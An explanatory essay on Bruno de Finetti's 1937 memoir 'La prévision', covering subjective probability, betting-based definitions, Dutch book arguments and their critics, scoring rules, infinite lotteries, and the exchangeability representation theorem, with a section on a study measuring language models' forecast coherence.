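# De Finetti's "La prévision" (1937): coherence, Dutch books and subjective probability

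## What is "La prévision", and what does it say a probability is?

*La prévision: ses lois logiques, ses sources subjectives* ("Foresight: its logical laws, its subjective sources") is a 68-page memoir on the foundations of probability by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, published in 1937 in the *Annales de l'Institut Henri Poincaré*. De Finetti's thesis is that a probability is always one person's degree of belief that a particular event will happen. On this view, the laws of probability, such as the rule for adding the probabilities of incompatible outcomes, work much as the laws of logic do for assertions. They require a person's opinions to be consistent with one another, but they don't determine what those opinions should be, for example about tomorrow's weather.

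De Finetti (1906–1985) was born in Innsbruck to an Italian family with Austrian citizenship (Anichini 2020, *B.de Finetti a great probabilist and a great man*). In the mid-1930s he was working as an actuary in Trieste. *La prévision* grew out of five lectures he gave at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris in May 1935, and its foreword is dated December 1936. Two of its six chapters concern the meaning of probability and the origin of its laws, two develop the theory of exchangeable events and quantities (roughly, those whose order makes no difference to a person's probabilities), and the last two draw conclusions about induction and prediction.

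Most of the ideas in "La prévision" were several years old by 1937. Morini, in *Bruno de Finetti*, traces the claim that the laws of probability follow from coherence alone to a 1930 article. A set of betting prices is coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti also published the theorem on exchangeable events in 1930, in a technical note with almost no philosophy, and he set out the philosophy in a 1931 essay, *Probabilismo*. He first presented the theorem and the philosophy together in 1937, and Morini thinks that each is hard to understand without the other.

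The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had reached much the same view first. He wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and read a large part of it to a Cambridge club, but he died in 1930 and the essay was not published until 1931. De Finetti said that he had a complete exposition by April 1928, and he began publishing in 1930. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, concludes that the two men worked independently. Ramsey did not know that de Finetti existed, and de Finetti probably read Ramsey's essay only after the memoir was in print. Language was part of the reason, as de Finetti recalled knowing no English before his first visit to the United States in 1950, in a preface excerpted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)*. Galavotti (1991), in *The notion of subjective probability*, names the French mathematician Émile Borel as a forerunner of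 both, because he had treated probability as degree of belief in a 1924 book review.

For two decades few people took much notice of the memoir. According to Morini, that changed in the 1950s, when the American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage tied subjective probability to a theory of rational decision. An English translation appeared in 1964 in Henry Kyburg and Howard Smokler's anthology *Studies in Subjective Probability*, and de Finetti's Spanish translator says this was the version that circulated widely.

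### Equally likely cases and long-run frequencies

In chapter II, de Finetti rejects two existing accounts that explained probability without mentioning anyone's opinions. In the older one, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases. A die has six faces, three of them even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. This holds only if the six cases are equally probable, and de Finetti objects that somebody has to judge that they are. The symmetry of the die may be an excellent reason for that judgment, but the judgment is still an opinion. He also asks what it would mean for a person who thinks one face more probable than the others to be mistaken, since no result of the throw can show that the right degree of doubt beforehand was one sixth. He keeps the counting rule as a convenience for anyone who does judge the cases equally probable.

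The rival account, which Richard von Mises developed in its strictest form, identifies probability with the proportion of successes in a long, ideally endless, run of trials. For von Mises, the death of one named person this year has no probability, because it is not a run of trials. De Finetti thought this excluded the cases for which people most need probabilities. In *On the Probability Concept*, De Finetti (1933) had started from the conjectures everyone makes in practical life and used a budget as the example. He uses "event" only for a single fact that will turn out true or false, such as this toss of the coin or this person's death before the end of the year. Two tosses are therefore two events, and anyone who calls them repetitions of one event has already judged that the differences between them, such as the hand or the height of the throw, do not matter.

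He does accept that probabilities and frequencies have something to do with each other, and he derives the connection. Take any n events, and let p₁, …, pₙ be one person's probabilities for them. Let ωₖ be the probability, for the same person, that exactly k of them happen. Coherence then requires

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 0·ω₀ + 1·ω₁ + 2·ω₂ + … + n·ωₙ.

The sum of the probabilities of n events equals the expected number that happen, because both are the price of a bundle of tickets that pays 1 for each event that happens. Dividing by n shows that the average probability of the events equals the expected frequency of successes among them. The events need not be similar or independent. For example, someone who gives probability 0.5 to rain tomorrow, 0.2 to a late train and 0.8 to a candidate's victory has an expected frequency of 0.5 for the three.

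De Finetti's mortality example shows how little this identity determines. Suppose a person expects 13 deaths in a year among 1,000 people. The person's thousand probabilities must then average 0.013, but the person will give 0.013 to each only if they regard all thousand as equally at risk. One of the thousand, Monsieur A, belongs to the group of people his age, and also to narrower groups by trade, say, or by state of health, each with its own death rate. No table of rates can determine which group to use. Anyone who picks one has judged that Monsieur A is at the same risk as its other members. The person must also get from the deaths of past years to the number expected this year. De Finetti thinks people normally take this step, and he leaves its explanation to the theory of exchangeable events. An insurer might answer that all insurers make these judgements in the same way. De Finetti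 could accept that, but he denies that their agreement points to some further quantity, the true probability, about which they all agree.

### A price for a bet

If a probability is a state of mind, we need a way to measure it. De Finetti wanted what he called an operational definition, an idea he took from the American physicist Percy Bridgman. The model for such a definition was Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, until Einstein asked how anyone would check and gave a procedure using light signals. In a passage that Suppes quotes in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, de Finetti generalises the lesson, saying that a notion is a word without meaning as long as nobody knows how to verify, in practice, a statement that contains it. His mathematical example is whether 1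 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals ½, which was a mystery until mathematicians defined what they meant by a limit. The series has no sum under the ordinary limit, but its sum is ½ under Cesàro's, which averages the partial sums.

De Finetti measures probability with a compulsory bet. A person names a betting price p for an event E. An opponent then chooses a stake S, which may be positive or negative, and the person must exchange the certain sum pS for the sum S payable if E happens. De Finetti defines p as the measure of the probability of E for that person.

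Suppose the price is 0.6. If the opponent sets S at 100, the person pays 60 and collects 100 if E happens. If the opponent sets S at −100, the person receives 60 and pays 100 if E happens. Hiding the sign of S gives the person a reason to name the price they think is fair, which Gillies illustrates with a share dealer. A dealer who knows that the client wants to sell will quote low, and one who knows that the client wants to buy will quote high. A dealer who doesn't know which does best to quote what the shares seem to be worth. Gillies adds that de Finetti used to have his students name prices for Italian football results, and that the porter, whom he had invited to join in, nearly always did best.

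The betting procedure works only for events that people can eventually check, because otherwise the bets can't be settled. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, regards this restriction as fundamental to the theory. Gillies sees it as a limit of the method, since betting cannot measure anyone's belief in a universal scientific law.

### Money, opponents and reluctant bettors

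Money is an awkward measure of belief. Someone with savings of 500 who must bet at a stake of 500 will want to pay well below the price that matches their degree of belief, and to receive well above it for taking the other side, because losing that much would hurt more than winning it would help. No single p expresses both attitudes. Ramsey therefore measured stakes in utility, meaning how much the person values an outcome, and de Finetti conceded in a 1964 footnote that such a formulation could be better. A simpler solution is to keep the stakes small. Ramsey objected that people don't care about trivial sums, but Gillies replies that an experimenter can look for a sum between trivial and ruinous. Gillies also finds a one-pound bet on rain more plausible than Ramsey's alternative, in which a person ranks all possible courses of the world.

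A better-informed opponent causes a worse problem, and keeping the stakes small doesn't solve it. Suppose the opponent already knows whether E will happen, always takes the winning side, and bets with a stake of 100. A person whose degree of belief is 0.6 and who names 0.6 expects to lose 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48. If the same person names 1 instead, the expected loss is only 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the person does better by misreporting their degree of belief. De Finetti came to take this problem seriously. In one of his last papers, which Gillies quotes, he wrote that betting strictly belongs to the theory of games, and that he had therefore turned to rules for scoring forecasts.

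In 1937 he already had a route that avoids both money and opponents. Before he introduces any bets, he sets out four axioms that concern only comparisons between events:

1. Of any two events, a person finds one more probable, or finds them equally probable.
2. An uncertain event is more probable than an impossible one and less probable than a certain one.
3. If A is more probable than B, and B more probable than C, then A is more probable than C.
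4. If E is incompatible with A and with B, then "E or A" is more probable than "E or B" exactly when A is more probable than B.

Comparisons with a lottery can put a number on a person's probability without anyone staking money. Suppose she judges that each of a lottery's 100 tickets is equally likely to win. If she thinks rain tomorrow is more probable than a win for someone holding 62 tickets, and less probable than a win for someone holding 64, her probability of rain is between 0.62 and 0.64. A lottery with more tickets narrows this range.

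The four axioms are not enough on their own to construct the whole theory, although De Finetti wrote that they were. Suppes cites a counterexample that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published in 1959. With only five possible outcomes, an ordering of events can satisfy every axiom and still not match any assignment of probabilities. Adding the lottery solves this problem. Suppes proved that with n equally likely standard outcomes to compare against, the upper and lower bounds on any event's probability differ by at most 1/n. Probability can therefore be defined without money, provided that people really can compare any event with a holding of lottery tickets.

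People often cannot name a single price for a bet, or would rather not, but the betting definition requires one. In 1961 the British statistician Cedric Smith proposed a gentler scheme in which people name two prices. They would buy the bet below the lower price, sell it above the higher one, and do neither in between. De Finetti and Savage replied the next year with an example that Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) examine in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. A seller offers 100 tickets, priced at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, each of which pays 100 if event A happens. Another 100 tickets at the same prices each pay 100 if A does not happen. A buyer with the single probability 0.63 takes the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it, and ends up 3,581 ahead if A happens and 981 ahead if it does not. A buyer with a lower price of 0.53 and an upper price of 0.73 takes 53 and 27, and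 ends up 3,491 or 891 ahead, 90 less in either case.

Vicig and Seidenfeld object that the example works only if the cautious buyer considers each ticket in isolation, and the arithmetic supports them. The twenty tickets this buyer did not buy cost 910 together and pay 1,000 whatever happens, so even a person with no opinion about A could see that they are worth buying as a set.

De Finetti also gives a broader answer that does not depend on the tickets. He grants that nobody's opinions are exact, and compares his exact numbers with the idealised quantities of physics, which no instrument measures exactly either. In *Probabilismo* he had replaced his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who grades beliefs without hesitation. The fiction is useful because imprecision spreads through calculations. In his example, the probability that a doctor will come is between 0.80 and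 0.95, and the probability that the doctor, having come, will cure the patient is between 0.25 and 0.40. It follows only that the probability of both is between 0.20 and 0.38. In 1937 he also wrote that people need rules for working out some probabilities from others precisely because some are difficult to judge directly.

The comparison with physics makes measuring a probability seem somewhat simpler than it is. De Finetti admitted in 1931 that measuring a feeling is much vaguer than measuring a physical quantity. A table also has a fairly precise length before anyone measures it, but it is much less obvious that a person has a probability of 0.63 for rain before being pressed for a number.

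### Definition or measurement?

De Finetti is commonly read as a behaviourist, for whom a degree of belief is a disposition to bet at certain prices. Berkovitz disagrees, and argues that de Finetti's operational definition was a way of measuring opinions that exist before the bet and that other people cannot observe directly. The best evidence is that de Finetti worried that money and cunning opponents could distort the price a person names. If that price were her degree of belief by definition, nothing could distort it, a point Berkovitz takes from Eriksson and Hájek. Berkovitz instead calls de Finetti an instrumentalist, for whom probabilities are tools for coping with uncertainty that a person ought to arrive at by rigorous reasoning from all the available information.

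Berkovitz relies mainly on the later writings, however, and in one of these, the 1974 preface in Bayesian Spectacles, de Finetti describes the subjective theory as "fully justified on a normative-behaviouristic basis". Both camps can find support in the memoir. De Finetti introduces p with the words "by definition", but he also presents the bets as a way to make precise a "trivial and obvious" idea, that the terms on which people would bet reveal their degrees of probability, which implies that those degrees already exist. The measurement reading probably fits 1937 better, because it makes sense of his offering two procedures, bets and comparisons with equally likely cases. De Finetti treated these as two ways of finding the same number, whereas Bridgman held that different sets of operations define different concepts.

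## Why must degrees of belief obey the laws of probability?

Suppose a spectator names betting prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three teams left in a tournament, one of which must win. Under de Finetti's rules, the opponent chooses the stakes. If the opponent sets each stake at 1, the spectator pays 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 and collects 1 whichever team wins, losing 0.2. If the prices were instead 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the opponent would set each stake at −1, and the spectator would receive 0.9 and pay out 1, losing 0.1. A combination of bets that makes one side lose whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

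De Finetti's proof covers any number of outcomes and any choice of stakes. Take n events of which exactly one must happen, with prices p₁, …, pₙ and stakes S₁, …, Sₙ. If event number h happens, the person collects Sₕ after paying for all n bets, and the gain is

Gₕ = Sₕ − (p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ).

There is one such equation for each outcome. An opponent can choose the gains first and solve for the stakes that produce them whenever the determinant of the system, 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ), is not zero. If the prices do not sum to 1, the opponent can therefore impose any losses at all. For example, stakes of 10, 9 and 8 cost the spectator 11 altogether, so the spectator loses 1, 2 or 3, depending on the winner.

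If the prices do sum to 1, no choice of stakes works. Multiply each gain by the price of its event and add up the results:

p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ = 0.

A coherent price cannot be negative, because a person who set a negative price would pay the opponent to take a ticket that cannot lose. The gains therefore have a weighted average of zero, so they cannot all be losses.

The addition rule follows. Let A and B be incompatible events, and let N be the event that neither happens. Coherent prices for A, B and N sum to 1, and so do coherent prices for "A or B" and N. So the price of "A or B" must equal the price of A plus the price of B.

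Philosophers call the first half of this result the Dutch book theorem and the second half its converse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the converse to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955, though de Finetti's identity already implies it for a complete list of incompatible events. The argument needs the converse because avoiding a sure loss would be little reason to obey the laws of probability if people who obeyed them could still suffer one.

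### Conditional bets and intervals

The doctor example in *Probabilismo* relied on a rule for multiplying probabilities, which de Finetti also derives from bets. He defines the probability of E given H as the price of a bet on E that is cancelled and refunded if H is false.

Suppose a person assigns probability 0.8 to the doctor coming, and 0.3 to a cure if the doctor comes. The probability that the doctor comes and cures the patient should then be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the person assigns it 0.30 instead, the opponent can guarantee that the person loses 0.06 by setting stakes of 1 on "comes and cures", −0.3 on "comes", and −1 on the conditional bet. If the doctor stays away, the person has paid 0.30 for the first bet and received 0.24 for the second, and the third is called off. If the doctor comes, the person also receives 0.30 for the third bet but pays out 0.3 on the second, so the loss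 is the same. If the doctor also cures the patient, the person wins 1 on the first bet and pays out 1 on the third, which leaves the loss unchanged.

In general, let h be the price of H, q the price of E given H, and r the price of both together. The determinant of the three equations for the gains is r − hq, so coherence requires r = hq. Textbooks usually define the probability of E given H as r divided by h, but de Finetti derives this relation as a theorem about three prices that a person names at the same time. The theorem does not cover what the person should think after learning that H is true.

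Once a person has assigned some probabilities, coherence fixes certain others exactly and limits others to a range. Suppose a person gives 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B. These events have four constituents, the finest outcomes they distinguish: both happen, only A happens, only B happens, or neither happens. The probability of both cannot exceed 0.6, because a bet on A pays whenever a bet on both does. It cannot be below 0.3, because the probability of "A or B", which is 0.6 + 0.7 minus the probability of both, would then exceed 1. Any value from 0.3 to 0.6 is coherent, but if the person chooses 0.5, the probability of "A or B" must be 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.8.

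The same reasoning works for any new event. If some combination of a fixed sum and bets on events that already have prices always pays the same as a bet on the new event, the cost of that combination is the only coherent price for the new bet. Otherwise, the coherent prices form an interval. Its upper end is the cost of the cheapest combination that always pays at least as much as the new bet, and its lower end is the cost of the most expensive combination that never pays more.

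De Finetti also observed that coherent opinions form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is coherent too. For the three teams, one person might have prices of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and another 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The averages of their prices are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which also sum to 1. If we plot each set of three prices as a point in space, the coherent ones fill a flat triangle. Each corner represents certainty that a particular team will win. The spectator's original prices lie just off this triangle. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one point in the triangle to another.

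### A fair lottery over all whole numbers

So far the number of events has been finite. Most mathematicians also assume countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to an infinite sequence of incompatible events. Andrey Kolmogorov included it in his axioms in the 1930s, and the usual proofs of results such as the strong law of large numbers depend on it. De Finetti was willing to use it where it helped but refused to make it a requirement of coherence.

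De Finetti's test case was a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Someone who thinks this lottery is fair must give every ticket the same probability. That probability cannot be positive, since even one in a million would take the total above 1 after a million and one tickets. Every ticket therefore has probability 0, although one of them is certain to win. Finite additivity allows this because it requires only that each finite batch of tickets also has probability 0, but countable additivity forbids it because an infinite sum of zeros is still zero. Under countable additivity, everyone must assign most of the probability, say 99 per cent, to some finite batch of tickets. In a passage quoted in *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024), de Finetti finds it strange that a formal axiom should impose such a bias instead of being neutral.

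There is a Dutch book against the fair lottery. If a person prices every ticket at 0, an opponent who sets a stake of −1 on each will pay nothing and collect 1 on the winning ticket. De Finetti knew of this objection and replied by questioning an assumption behind all Dutch books, that bets which are fair one at a time are also fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which this assumption fails. A man has 4 dollars and needs 2 of them for the bus. He might accept either of two bets that cost 2 dollars each, but not both, because losing both would leave him without the bus fare.

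De Finetti admitted that the assumption is strictly false, since people dislike risk. He thought it close enough to the truth for the addition and product rules, whose proofs need at most three small bets, but he saw no reason to extend it to infinitely many. He therefore called a set of prices coherent if no finite combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. This reply is reasonable, especially since nobody could settle an infinite number of bets.

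The American mathematician Lester Dubins pointed out to de Finetti a more troubling consequence of the fair lottery. Suppose a coin toss decides how a machine will choose a number. If the coin lands heads, the machine runs the fair infinite lottery; if it lands tails, the machine chooses 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every number has probability 0 after heads and a positive probability after tails, so the probability of heads given any particular number is 0. A person who now gives heads probability 1/2 therefore knows that learning the number will reduce that probability to 0, whichever number appears.

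De Finetti wrote that such surprises "are called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson calls this disingenuous and considers the person's opinions very close to a contradiction. He proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each proposition in an infinite sequence has probability 1, then so does the proposition that all of them are true. This rules out the fair lottery, in which "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have probability 1, although they cannot all be true. Howson proposes the rule because he thinks deduction ought to carry certainty from premises to conclusions.

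However, he has to limit the rule to sequences. A point chosen at random on a line has probability 0 of landing on any exact position, yet it must land somewhere, so an unlimited rule would forbid every continuous distribution. Howson answers that nobody measures a position to infinitely many decimal places. But if it is acceptable for a point to land on a position that had probability 0, it is not obvious why a lottery ticket must be different.

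### From a sure loss to irrationality

Even with finitely many events, the theorem concerns only prices and bets. Concluding that the spectator is irrational requires a further step, and critics have found several problems with that step. Real bookmakers do not know the spectator's degrees of belief, and the spectator can refuse to bet unless bets are compulsory, as they are in de Finetti's setup.

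The Australian philosopher Alan Hájek objected that incoherent prices always permit a sure gain as well as a sure loss. If the opponent in the first example reverses every stake, the spectator receives 1.2 and pays out 1, gaining 0.2 whichever team wins. If the possible loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, the possible gain seems an equally good reason to break them. Hájek calls this the "Czech Book Argument".

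Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent spectator whose prices are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 would gladly buy the three tickets at 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25, for a total of 0.9, and so make a sure gain of 0.1. Sure gains are therefore available to everyone, but only an incoherent person will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, so losses and gains are asymmetrical again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this repair still does not show that an incoherent person is irrational, because someone surrounded by generous bookmakers would do well to be incoherent.

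Many defenders of the argument therefore say that a Dutch book matters because it reveals an inconsistency, not because the person loses money. Ramsey had written that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability would depend on the form in which someone offered the options, "which would be absurd". The spectator, for example, values a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1, but values the same payment at 1.2 when it comes as three tickets. On this reading, the inconsistency would exist even if nobody ever offered a bet.

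Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, accepts that the problem is inconsistency but denies that it is an inconsistency of preference. He imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If some of them thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", their beliefs would surely be flawed, although they would never choose between bets. He also finds a tension in defining degrees of belief by preferences. The laws of probability are only interesting as a standard if people can break them, for example by being confident of rain without being at least as confident of "rain or snow". But if people can be confident of rain without the belief that ought to accompany it, they can presumably also be confident of rain without preferring the ticket that pays if it rains.

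Christensen proposes a looser connection between belief and betting, in which a degree of belief "sanctions as fair" a bet at the matching odds, other things being equal, whether or not the person would take the bet. If a set of beliefs sanctions bets that together must lose, and anyone can work this out without knowing any facts about the world, the fault lies in the beliefs. He does not regard this argument as a conclusive proof.

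Howson and Peter Urbach had offered a similar argument, in which a person's degree of belief is the price they regard as fair. The Dutch book theorem shows that incoherent prices cannot all be fair, so an incoherent person is like someone who believes statements that cannot all be true. One objection is that a person may know that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable but have no idea which. They may then believe it to degree ½ while knowing that ½ is not the fair price.

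Both versions also assume that bets which are fair separately are fair together, so the man with the bus fare is a counterexample to them too. Christensen later restricted his argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each extra dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the fault then lies in the combination of these agents' beliefs and preferences, which tells us little about anyone else's beliefs. It also cites the philosopher Brian Hedden's point that the standard way of calculating whether a bet is fair already assumes one of the laws the argument is meant to establish, because it weights the event's not happening by 1 minus the probability that it happens.

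The Dutch book argument is probably best understood as a claim about people who use their probabilities to value bets in the standard way. If such people are incoherent, they put two different prices on the same thing, and they can discover this by arithmetic alone. The argument is much weaker for people whose beliefs have no such connection with bets.

### Penalties instead of bets

De Finetti came to prefer a different argument, without an opponent. A forecaster names a number for each event and later suffers a penalty, called the Brier score, equal to the square of the difference between that number and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for naming 0.6 and 0.40 for naming 1. When betting against a well-informed opponent, the same person can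 do better by naming 1.

The spectator's prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 incur a total penalty of 0.50 if the first team wins, 0.70 if the second does and 0.90 if the third does. Subtracting about 0.067 from each price makes them sum to 1 and lowers the penalties to about 0.487, 0.687 and 0.887. The new forecast does better whichever team wins, so the spectator had no reason to prefer the old one. As Howson notes, de Finetti proved in general that a set of numbers is coherent exactly when no other set would have a lower penalty in every case.

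The American philosopher James Joyce developed this into an argument about truth. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, he argues that the Dutch book argument is unsuitable for justifying a rule about belief because it is practical. He starts instead from what it means for degrees of belief to be accurate, and claims that degrees of belief that break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could have been, however the world turns out.

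This argument avoids the difficulties about money and bookmakers, but it depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square. The total penalty for a coherent forecast of one third for each team would then always be 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while the penalty for an incoherent forecast of 0 for every team would always be 1. A defender of the argument must therefore explain why the squared penalty, or another with the same properties, is the right one. Such a penalty encourages honest forecasts, which is a good reason to use it, though perhaps not a conclusive one. The argument also needs further assumptions to yield countable additivity, so it does not settle the dispute over infinite lotteries.

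### Testing language models

De Finetti's theorem also provides a practical test, since anyone who knows how a set of events are logically related can check whether their probabilities are coherent without waiting to see what happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 language models this way. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They used four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, and they asked about each event in a separate session. The sample was 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date in late 2025.

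Andrews and Sarkar measured a model's incoherence as the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. This is a linear programming problem, in which a computer searches for the stakes that maximize the opponent's profit in the worst case. The sizes of the stakes may sum to no more than 1, since otherwise the opponent could increase any guaranteed profit without limit by raising the stakes.

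In one case a model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. An opponent can buy a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sell a third of a unit of the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the opponent keeps a third of the difference, or 0.0111 per unit staked. The spectator's prices for the three teams would yield 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.067, which is also the amount we had to subtract from each price to make them coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit always equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any one probability.

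The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the lower figure is far more than rounding could produce. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking them by accuracy gave a similar order to ranking them by guaranteed profit, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have learned about the period in training, which could have affected their accuracy scores. Andrews and Sarkar also warn that coherent forecasts can be inaccurate, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow is still coherent.

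Daniel Paleka and colleagues had already tested language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), using a selection of rules that forecasts ought to obey. According to Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka's team also found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate, and showed that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average whatever the outcome, much as the spectator's can. Andrews and Sarkar's method catches every violation within a given set of events, including those that no simple rule detects.

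In further experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended heavily on how it was asked. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase incoherence about tenfold. Incoherence rose most when the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but having a gut feeling of "around 70%", or said they felt optimistic. Even mentioning the morning's coffee had a measurable effect. Randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, however, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently give coherent probabilities when the prompt included the related events, but most users ask about one event at a time.

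## How can purely subjective opinions learn from experience?

Coherence constrains the prices a person names at one time. It does not explain why someone who has watched a coin land heads 70 times in 100 should expect more heads than tails in later tosses. De Finetti takes up this problem in chapter III, and it is harder for him than for his opponents. Someone who believes in objective probabilities can say that the coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads, and that the 100 tosses are evidence about it. De Finetti had rejected such probabilities, so he had to explain the influence of past frequencies using only the person's opinions.

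De Finetti's example is a coin of irregular shape. Suppose a person gives heads probability 0.5 on every toss and treats the tosses as independent, so that the probability of any series of results is the product of the probabilities of the single results. This person's probability of heads on toss 101 is still 0.5, whether the first 100 tosses gave 70 heads or 100. Someone who treats the tosses as independent has in effect decided beforehand that earlier results give no information about later ones, which few people would believe of a misshapen coin.

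People usually think the order of the results is irrelevant. Events are exchangeable for a person who gives the same probability to all sequences of the same length with the same number of successes. De Finetti called such events "équivalents" in 1937. With three coin tosses, for instance, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads must all have the same probability.

If a person judges tosses of a coin exchangeable, the results of earlier tosses can change the probability they give to later ones. A person might give probability 1/3 to two heads in two tosses, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each of the mixed results. Heads then has probability 1/2 on either toss, but after the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3. Independent tosses with a constant probability are also exchangeable, but in that special case the probability of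 heads on the second toss would stay at 1/2.

### The representation theorem

De Finetti proved that if a person regards an unlimited sequence of events as exchangeable, the person's probability for r successes in n events must have the form

P(r successes in n) = C(n,r) ∫ ξ^r (1−ξ)^(n−r) dΦ(ξ),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. C(n,r) is the number of orders in which r successes can occur among n events. The variable ξ stands for a possible success rate, and ξ^r (1−ξ)^(n−r) is the probability that someone sure of that rate, who treated the events as independent, would give to one particular order. The mixing distribution Φ says how much weight each rate gets.

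Three people who all give heads probability 0.5 on the first toss can have different mixing distributions. The person who learns nothing puts all the weight on ξ = ½. Someone sure that the coin has two heads or two tails, but with no idea which, puts half the weight on 0 and half on 1, and will be certain after a single toss. The person who gave 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 could be spreading the weight uniformly over all rates.

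The proof starts from cₖ, the probability that k given events all happen. Under exchangeability, this is the same whichever k events we pick. We then take two separate runs of m events and compare their frequencies of success. If we multiply out the square of the difference, each term involves either the product of an event with itself, which has expectation c₁, or the product of two different events, which has expectation c₂. The expected squared difference is therefore 2(c₁ − c₂)/m. With c₁ = 1/2 and c₂ = 1/3, as in the uniform case, the typical difference is about 0.058 for runs of 100 and 0.006 for runs of 10,000. So even a person who has no idea what the frequency will be must be nearly certain that two long runs will have nearly the same frequency.

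It follows that as a run gets longer, the person's probabilities for the frequency in it, such as the probability that it will be below 0.6, converge to those given by a limiting distribution Φ, except perhaps at values where Φ jumps. De Finetti can therefore describe Φ as an opinion about frequencies that people could observe in long but finite runs. This part of the proof does not need countable additivity.

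Φ determines the cₖ. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 events succeed. Since all orders are equally probable, the probability that three particular events all succeed is the probability of drawing three white balls without replacement from an urn with 700 white balls in 1,000. That is 0.7 × 699/999 × 698/998, or about 0.3426, which is close to 0.7³ = 0.343. The difference shrinks to zero as the number of events grows. Averaging over the person's opinion about the frequency then gives cₖ = ∫ ξ^k dΦ(ξ), so the probabilities of all-success runs are the moments of Φ. Every other probability follows by subtraction. For example, a success followed by a failure has probability c₁ − c₂ = ∫ ξ(1−ξ) dΦ(ξ), and repeating the subtraction gives the general formula.

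Conversely, any Φ produces an exchangeable opinion. The modern statement, given in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023), is that a sequence of yes-or-no results is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences, and that the mixture is unique.

Statisticians had long described tosses of the misshapen coin as independent trials with a fixed but unknown probability. De Finetti thought this description made no sense. For him a probability is a person's opinion, so it cannot be an unknown feature of the coin, and if earlier tosses affect the person's expectations, the tosses are not independent for that person. The theorem lets him keep the calculations without the description, because anyone who judges the order of the tosses irrelevant will bet exactly like someone who believes in an unknown probability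 ξ and holds the opinion Φ about it.

### From frequencies to forecasts

The product rule now gives the forecast. After r successes in n trials, the probability of another success is the probability of those results followed by a success, divided by the probability of those results alone:

∫ ξ^(r+1) (1−ξ)^(n−r) dΦ(ξ) ÷ ∫ ξ^r (1−ξ)^(n−r) dΦ(ξ).

When Φ is uniform, the integral of ξ^a (1−ξ)^b is a! b!/(a+b+1)!, and the probability simplifies to (r+1)/(n+2). This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. An insurer who used it, and who regarded this year's policyholders as exchangeable with 10,000 earlier ones of whom 130 died, would give each a 131/10,002 probability of dying, or about 13 deaths per thousand. This calculation supplies the step from past deaths to expected deaths that de Finetti had left unexplained in chapter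 II.

The calculation was already familiar in Italy. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, the statistician Corrado Gini had made forecasts of this kind for the sex ratio at birth in 1911, using beta distributions as the mixing distributions. De Finetti worked under Gini in Rome until 1931. But Gini held that a probability is a frequency among all cases, so for him the distribution described uncertainty about a fact.

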